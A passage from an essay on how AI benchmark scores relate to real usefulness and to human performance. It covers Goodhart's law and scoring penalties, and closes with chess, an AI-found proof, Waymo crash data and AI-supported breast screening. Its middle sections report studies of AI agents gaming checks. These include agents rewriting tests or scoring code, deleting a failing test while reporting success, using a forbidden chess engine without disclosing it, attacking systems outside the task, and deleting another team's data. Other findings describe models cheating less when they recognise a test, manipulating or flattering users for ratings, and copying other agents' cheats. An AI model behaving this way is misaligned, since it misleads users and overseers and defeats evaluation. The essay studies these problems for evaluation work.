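Simulated users are cheaper still, but the Oxford results suggest caution in relying on them. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. Their scores didn't predict which scenarios real users would find hard to diagnose, and only weakly predicted where people would choose the wrong action. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users probably have too few human biases and don't get tired, and recommend them only for early screening. Even for that purpose, a developer would first need to check them against real people, because a simulated patient that always mentions the key symptom could hide the problem the developer is looking for.

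Kulveit and colleagues also give examples of people and AI together doing better than either alone. In one study, people and language models judged how well published research reviews had been conducted and reported. In one of the tests, when the person and the model agreed, they were right on 89% to 96% of the items. The remaining quarter to a third of the items were left for someone else. This is a sensible way to use two imperfect judges, because their agreement is a sign that the answer is right, but the comparison should include the extra reviewer's work.

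Another objection is that some systems, such as driverless taxis, are meant to work alone and shouldn't be judged by how well they collaborate with their users. Kulveit and colleagues agree that a driverless taxi needs thorough tests on its own, but point out that it shares the road with human drivers and that staff monitor the fleet. Similarly, patients using the AI that Emanuel and colleagues expect by 2030 would still have to describe their symptoms, understand the advice and take the medicine, even with no physician involved. Testing the AI properly would therefore require real patients.

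## Scores and what users want

In one OSWorld task, a user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big to click on at 260% zoom and wants to zoom out. The automatic checker passes a model even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10%, which Epoch AI found could happen by clicking a particular spot on the zoom bar.

The checker uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome people care about. It measures whether the zoom level went down, while the user wants cells that are small enough to click and large enough to read. From 260% down to about 100%, lowering the zoom mostly helps the user. Below that, the sheet gets harder to use, but the checker still counts the lower zoom as a success.

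Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but the law fits AI development well, because developers train models on automatic checks and keep the versions that score highest.

Suppose an agent does 60 of 100 tasks properly, and the benchmark's checks also pass one of its 40 bad results. It scores 61, close to the number of tasks it did properly. Another version also does 60 tasks properly but has learned to satisfy the checks, so 30 of its bad results pass. It scores 90 but is no more useful than the first. If the human baseline is 72, only the second version gets a better-than-human score.

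Suppose that 5% of the versions a developer could train have learned this trick. A developer who trains two and keeps the higher-scoring one has about a 10% chance of picking one that has. If the developer trains 50, the chance is 92% ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). The winner of the same test is therefore much less trustworthy when it was chosen from more versions.

### Misunderstanding or cheating?

A model that zooms out to 10% may just have clicked in the wrong place. The test is badly specified, and a model can benefit from that without any information about the checker. Other cases are harder to explain as accidents. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code.

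The usual term, reward hacking, covers both kinds of case. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This definition doesn't specify whether the agent knew the intent.

An agent's written reasoning sometimes helps to show whether it knew its report was inaccurate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent asked to update a program's tests. It couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted that test and told the user that the tests had been converted. It had noted in its reasoning that it removed a failing test, so it evidently knew about the deletion, which the user couldn't have learned of from the summary. Zhang found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

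The chess experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) is more ambiguous. The instructions told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs. Astra had access to such a program and used it in all 20 games. It won 19 and drew one, and did not mention using the program in its final report. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what one can work out by one's own thinking, Astra did not use the program in any of five games.

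Five games is a small sample, and an agent that cheated 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of playing all five fairly. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck. Astra followed the rule once someone had spelled it out, which supports Hoang's view that the original wording was partly to blame. I'm less sure that it clears Astra completely. Most people taking a test of their chess ability would realise without a definition that they shouldn't consult a computer, and a user who read only the final report would have been badly misled about how Astra won.

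In cybersecurity tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden code. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a computer that wasn't part of the task. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time. They often described the actions as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding. But in some cases a model had considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead.

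Researchers also disagree about how to read such reasoning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. When the models took a shortcut, they gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cases. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of AI, cites this finding in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) as part of its evidence that much reward hacking looks deliberate. Thaman thought it suggested that models often see their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Both could be right, since a model can take a shortcut deliberately and believe that the rules permit it.

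The agent's reasons make little difference to a user who receives a bad result, but the remedy depends on them. OSWorld's designers could fix the zoom task by accepting only levels between, say, 80% and 150%. A clearer rule would also help an agent that misunderstood its instructions. But an agent that looks for weaknesses in the checker will probably find another, so its developer has to change the training.

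### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It reports how often 20 models cheated while acting as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

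| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the exact order of the leading models is uncertain, but the difference between them and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. A buyer couldn't have guessed these differences from test scores alone. Claude Opus 5, for instance, completed all of Mercor's month-end closes without an error but cheated in about one in seven of Gray Swan's runs.

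These low rates may understate how often the models cheat in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with an obvious but forbidden shortcut, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised some of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, it could cheat more often at work than the 4.1% measured there. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

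Cheating rates also depend on the scenarios chosen. Gray Swan measured the same rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but on peralice's own tasks Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. So neither set of figures gives the chance that an agent will cheat on a particular company's work, though they are better evidence of which models need close supervision.

Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Such a race would make the cheating rate a target, so Goodhart's law would apply to it too. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train a model on them, but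 a model that has learned to recognise tests in general could still score well without becoming more honest.

### What a wrong answer costs

A system can also fail its users without cheating, if the scoring ignores something they care about. Most benchmarks of factual questions count right answers and treat a wrong answer the same as no answer. Suppose two systems and a human expert answer 100 questions:

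| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | Score if it costs 1 point | Score if it costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| System B | 75 | 3 | 22 | 75 | 72 | 63 |
| Human expert | 78 | 2 | 20 | 78 | 76 | 70 |

Under the usual scoring, only A beats the expert. If each wrong answer loses four points, A's 20 errors cancel its 80 right answers, so it scores no better than a system that declines every question. B then scores far higher than A, and the expert beats both.

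To find where A and B change places, let $c$ be the cost of a wrong answer. They are level when

$$80 - 20c = 75 - 3c$$

which gives $c = 5/17 \approx 0.29$. So B is the better system for anyone who loses more than about 0.29 points from a wrong answer, if a right one is worth a point. In most jobs that is a low bar. Someone who looks up a drug dose or a filing deadline would lose much more from a confident mistake than they gain from a correct answer.

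Declining also inconveniences the user, who then has to find the answer elsewhere. If a wrong answer loses four points, B still scores higher as long as each declined question loses less than about 2.9.

The same arithmetic tells a system when to guess. If it has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average, which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the system should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of four points, more than 80%. A developer who trains a system on a benchmark without penalties is therefore training it to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes this criticism of every major set of factual questions, but adds that attempts that might fail can be useful in other tasks, such as writing new features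 for a program. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't get right, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of answering partially or admitting that it doesn't know. In the example above, A's rate is 100% and B's is 12%.

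The rates vary widely among the best current models. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest, at 4%. In November 2026 the company measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

A low rate doesn't make a model the best, though. Any model could reach 0% by declining every question, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score after penalties, 67. It got 79% of the questions right, so it got about 12% wrong, the difference between the two numbers. That means it gave a wrong answer on roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, almost as often as Astra. It came first because it got so many questions right.

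Which model a user should prefer again depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Under the benchmark's own rule, a model with a 4% rate would need to get about 68% of the questions right to match Fable 5.2. If a wrong answer loses four points, Fable 5.2's score falls to about 31, and the model with the 4% rate could match it with only 41% right.

Models have improved quickly on this test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when Artificial Analysis introduced it in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. Fable 5.2 scored 67 after Artificial Analysis made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

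### Training on approval

Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Approval is a reasonable proxy for helpfulness because people usually like help, but they also like agreement. Suppose one user in ten describes a bad plan, and 80% of those users would give a thumbs-up to praise but only 50% to an honest warning. A chatbot that always praises would then have an overall approval rating three percentage points higher than one that warns those users, while failing everyone who needed the warning.

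In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model praised users' ideas too lavishly, including some terrible ones. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its scores looked good and early users seemed to like it. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear exactly how much the ratings contributed.

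In a controlled experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else normally, so an average over all users could easily have hidden the problem. Real users might react differently from simulated ones, and commercial developers combine ratings with other signals.

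Evidence also suggests that real people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, flattering replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Participants still rated those replies as better and trusted the flattering model more.

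If users rate a chatbot's advice above a human adviser's, it may be partly because the adviser was more willing to disagree with them. A tester could check this by asking users to rate the advice again after some weeks, or by asking independent experts to judge it.

Flattery was still a common complaint in 2026. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 9.1% of them as flattery and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody verified the reports, and they don't show what caused the behaviour, but they suggest that users who give a thumbs-up to flattery at first can resent it once they notice it.

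### People work to targets too

People do these things too. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, largely to meet sales targets. Students guess in exams that don't penalise wrong answers, and plenty of employees praise their boss's bad plans. Gray Swan's ranking compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether a typical agent cheats more than a typical employee would in the same scenarios.

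I think this reply is correct but incomplete, and a company that replaces a dishonest contractor with GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better off. But employers have had a long time to learn how people cheat, and they rely on references, audits and the threat of dismissal, whereas an agent has no career at risk. Asking an agent what it did also works poorly, since AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating. Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first assumed the grader had wrongly accused the model, but it had reported numbers that differed from the ones in its code.

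Cheating can spread among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. A manager who catches an agent cheating therefore also needs to remove its work from the shared record.

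Machines do have one advantage here: developers can change what they reward and run the test again the same day. Several benchmarks already reward more than finished tasks:

- About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature that the user asks for. The model passes only if it states that the task can't be done.
- OSWorld 2.0 includes tasks that an agent can complete only by asking the user a question.
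- In a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a document gets no credit if it contains a serious invention, even if it meets every other requirement.
- Efroni's benchmark plants shortcuts that a program can detect, so testers can count cheating without relying on a person or another AI model to notice it.

Rewarding honesty about failure works only if the tester catches enough lies. Suppose an agent has failed at a task. It scores 0 if it admits this, 1 if it claims success and nobody notices, and −4 if someone does. If the chance of being caught is $q$, a false claim earns on average

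$$(1 - q) - 4q = 1 - 5q$$

so lying pays whenever the tester catches fewer than 20% of false claims. If the tester catches only 10%, the penalty has to be more than nine points to make honesty the better policy. Where results are hard to check, as in much research, developers may do more good by improving detection than by raising the penalty.

No single penalty will suit every user, and many organisations already treat public scores with caution. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score didn't guarantee deployment, and product teams often built their own tests. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which matched the accuracy measured against experts' labels.

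Developers could make public scores more useful to such buyers by reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately. A hospital could then deduct ten points for each wrong answer, while a novelist looking for ideas could deduct none, and each would get a suitable ranking from the same test.

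## Cases where beating people meant being useful

Some systems that beat people have also been very useful, so superhuman results can't all be dismissed. Chess programs find better moves than any grandmaster, an OpenAI model has settled a famous problem in mathematics, and Waymo's driverless taxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

The goal in chess is to win, and the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to write an answer key or choose a proxy for success. A player who wants the best move can therefore trust a top program over any grandmaster, and professionals use such programs to prepare for their games.

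Testers can also keep measuring progress after people have fallen behind, because they can rank the programs by their games against each other. The usual system, Elo, gives each player a rating. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score an average of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game. A program rated 400 points above the world champion would score about 91% against the champion, and one rated 800 points above would score about 99%. The champion would lose so often to both that it would be hard to tell which was stronger. But the stronger program would also score 91% against the weaker one, so a match between them would soon settle it. From such matches, Manheim notes, we know that chess programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best grandmasters.

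Elo ratings assume that a player who does well against one opponent will do well against others of the same strength. This is usually true, although the program that beat KataGo at Go lost to amateurs.

### A proof that anyone can check

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An evenly spaced row gives $n - 1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives more, $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ for some constant $C$, and came to believe that nobody could do much better. The exponent gets closer to 1 as $n$ grows, because $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero.

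In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid is built from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose complexity increased with the number of points. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Sawin explains why people could easily have missed this. The most natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick one new number system and keep it fixed. Any choice gives Erdős's old result again, so there is no sign that changing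 systems would help.

Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The translation assumes two older theorems, which the researchers compared with the original papers by hand.

A proof like this needs no human baseline. The result is about points in a plane, so it is true regardless of who found it or how many attempts they needed. Mathematicians can build on it without knowing how the average mathematician would have done on the same problem with the same time limit.

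The result is harder to interpret as a comparison between AI and people. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, but Thomas Bloom points out that most of them were probably trying to prove the conjecture, since Erdős had believed it. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's proof. She may be right, but nobody had assembled such a group in 80 years.

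Wood also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Failures matter to users because somebody has to check them. If a share $p$ of a model's claimed proofs are valid and checking each one takes $c$ hours, each valid proof takes an average of $c/p$ hours of checking. If 2% are valid and a specialist needs 20 hours per proof, the average is 1,000 hours per valid proof. If the model also has to write its proofs in Lean, a computer can reject the bad ones with almost no human effort, and the specialist only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

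Bloom judges an AI proof by whether mathematicians have learned something new about the problem from it, and gives this one a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

### Crashes per million miles

Crash counts are evidence of how safe a driver is, though not proof. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

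| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Judging by the serious-injury figures, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, so Waymo may have been lucky. But even at the upper end of the 95% interval, about 8.8 crashes, it would be about 85% below the human figure.

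A fair comparison also requires similar roads. Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, so the human crash figures exclude freeways. They cover passenger vehicles in the same counties and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. They aren't adjusted for time of day because the public data on how far people drive don't include it. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results may not apply to places that do.

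The comparison is also difficult because people don't report every crash. Waymo has to report even minor contact that causes damage, while the American road-safety regulator estimates that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

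Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but it also publishes the data others need to repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article on the first 56.7 million miles, describes how researchers matched the vehicles, roads and locations. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave almost the same reductions for the 220 million miles up to March.

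The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer injuries, because those drivers are on its streets. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi with a sober professional driver would need a different comparison, and Waymo knows of no public data for one. Newer cars don't seem to explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models.

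Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough. If human drivers on these streets have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a system just as dangerous would still have about a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without a fatal crash ($e^{-2.71}$).

The effect on a whole city also depends on what the taxis replace. A ride that replaces a train journey adds a little risk and prevents no human driver's crash, so Waymo is wrong to argue that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo reduces injuries only if more than about 18% of its miles, including empty ones, replace miles that people would have driven. The actual share is probably well above that, since many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a car.

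### Cancers found and cancers missed

Good results on stored data don't guarantee good results in use. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, avoided this problem by testing an AI system on women who had come to be screened.

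In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI sorted the scans into those read by one radiologist and those read by two, and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group each went to only one radiologist. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

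Radiologists with AI also found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. But finding more cancers doesn't help patients if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results.

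| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that reading with AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, so the trial is good evidence that AI support isn't much worse at preventing interval cancers, but doesn't establish that AI support is better.

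The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had found 1.4 extra harmless cancers per 1,000 women and prevented no interval cancers at all, sensitivity would still have risen to

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.76} \approx 78\%$$

Most of the increase could therefore have occurred without any benefit to patients, but there is some evidence against this. An expert panel noted in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Longer follow-up would show whether fewer women develop advanced cancer.

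Even without that benefit, the trial supports using the system, because radiologists got at least comparable results with just over half the readings. MASAI doesn't show that AI could replace radiologists, since a radiologist still read every scan. Other programmes have also found more cancers with AI, including a German one with 463,094 women, but *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cautions that the gains depend on the tool and how clinics use it.

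### Rankings that hold when scores don't

Few developers can run a trial with 100,000 patients before each release, so they will keep relying on benchmarks. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are good at showing which of two models is better, even when the scores poorly predict how well either would do elsewhere.

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet. Models were less accurate on the rebuilt test set, a drop that *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* equates with about five years of progress, but their ranking held. The better models had a larger lead on the new photographs than on the old ones.

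Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a more extreme test. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found a similar pattern in language tests, where changing the mix of questions affected rankings less than scores.

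Rankings are still unreliable when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models. Only 15.8% of neighbouring models in its overall ranking had clearly different scores, and ten models were statistically tied at the top. A government office could use this ranking to rule out weak models but not to choose among the best ones.

Hardt's argument doesn't extend to comparisons with people. A harder test tends to lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts, which preserves their ranking, but it may affect people much less or much more. Suppose that model A scores 90% on a set of photographs, people score 88% and model B scores 85%. If A drops to 79% and B to 73% on new photographs while people stay at 88%, A is still better than B but no longer better than people.

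Shankar and colleagues tested trained people on the original ImageNet photographs and on a new set. The people did equally well on both, while every model did worse on the new set. Hardt (2025) therefore warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that test results can deceive us "especially when comparing humans and machines".

A claim that a system beats people depends on the absolute scores of both, so extending it to new tasks requires measuring people on those tasks too. When Waymo enters a new city, it compares its crash rate with that of the city's own drivers. Human injury rates vary by city, and Atlanta's is more than three times Phoenix's.

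### Verifiable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to confirm, and on open-ended ones. An open-ended task requires someone to decide what to try, what would count as good evidence and when to start again.

AI agents have beaten experts at AI research tasks where a program can measure every attempt, such as making a small language model train faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

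The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed good ideas, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

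Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost all the same problems, but stronger models have come out since. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, acknowledges that its lead researchers are known for their position on how fast AI will progress. They want people who disagree with them to help run future tests.

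Chess fits the distinction well, and the unit distance proof fits it partly. Mathematicians could verify the finished proof, but nobody told the model how to find it. Its search had to include the possibility that Erdős was wrong, and it tried ideas from many areas of mathematics before one worked. Much of this search was open-ended, so AI can succeed at some open-ended work. Being able to detect failed attempts along the way may help a great deal.

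Performance in driving and breast screening is harder to check. Nobody can confirm on the day that a clear scan was right, and a trip without a crash might still have involved bad driving. Crashes and later cancers eventually come to light, and over enough miles or patients they provide a reliable measure, but this makes testing slow and expensive.

In all four cases, people could recognise success without comparing the system's answers with human ones, and the measure was close to what they wanted. A win in chess is exactly what a player wants, and a valid proof settles the question a mathematician asked. Passengers and patients care about more than injuries and missed cancers, but these matter much more to them than a test score. An easy check alone doesn't make a system useful. Software tests are quick to run, but METR's review of AI-written code showed that they cover only part of what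 a project's maintainers want.

### When critics ask for more

Supporters of AI sometimes complain that critics raise the standard whenever a system passes a test. The reaction to the unit distance result gives this complaint some support. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, at first misheard that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, although Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample without success, remarks that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious".

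Gowers did have a reason for the relief. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Gowers also suggests how to make this kind of judgment less arbitrary, by measuring how much help an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. If the shortest sufficient hint is $k$ bits long and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

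$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hint could try all $2^k$ possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, although it was worth more than that here because so few people doubted the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the whole hint would be fairly short. The measure is still rough, but mathematicians could apply it equally to proofs by people and by AI, and agree on it before the next result arrives. Gowers didn't use it to dismiss this one, calling it a milestone and expecting AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

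Asking for more evidence is reasonable when the claim has grown. If a system does well on written medical cases and someone concludes that patients would be better off without physicians, as in the *JAMA* dispute, critics who ask for a trial aren't moving the standard, because the written cases never tested that conclusion. New evidence is also necessary when researchers find that a system can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, as when models labelled sentence pairs after reading only one of the sentences.

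It is unreasonable to hold a machine to a standard that the people it would replace don't meet. A city that bans driverless taxis until they never injure anyone will keep human drivers who injure people every day. Critics also shouldn't discard a sound result because they now want to know something else. The MASAI trial of AI-supported screening met the 20% limit on extra interval cancers that its researchers had set in advance. It didn't answer whether the screening saves lives, which is an important but separate question. Anyone who now insists on a 10% limit needs a reason that doesn't depend on having seen the result.

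Setting the standard early also makes it harder for developers to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. Waymo has already published the human fatal crash rates it plans to compare itself with once it has driven enough miles. If its own rate turns out to be much lower, critics who accepted the comparison beforehand will have little reason to reject it.
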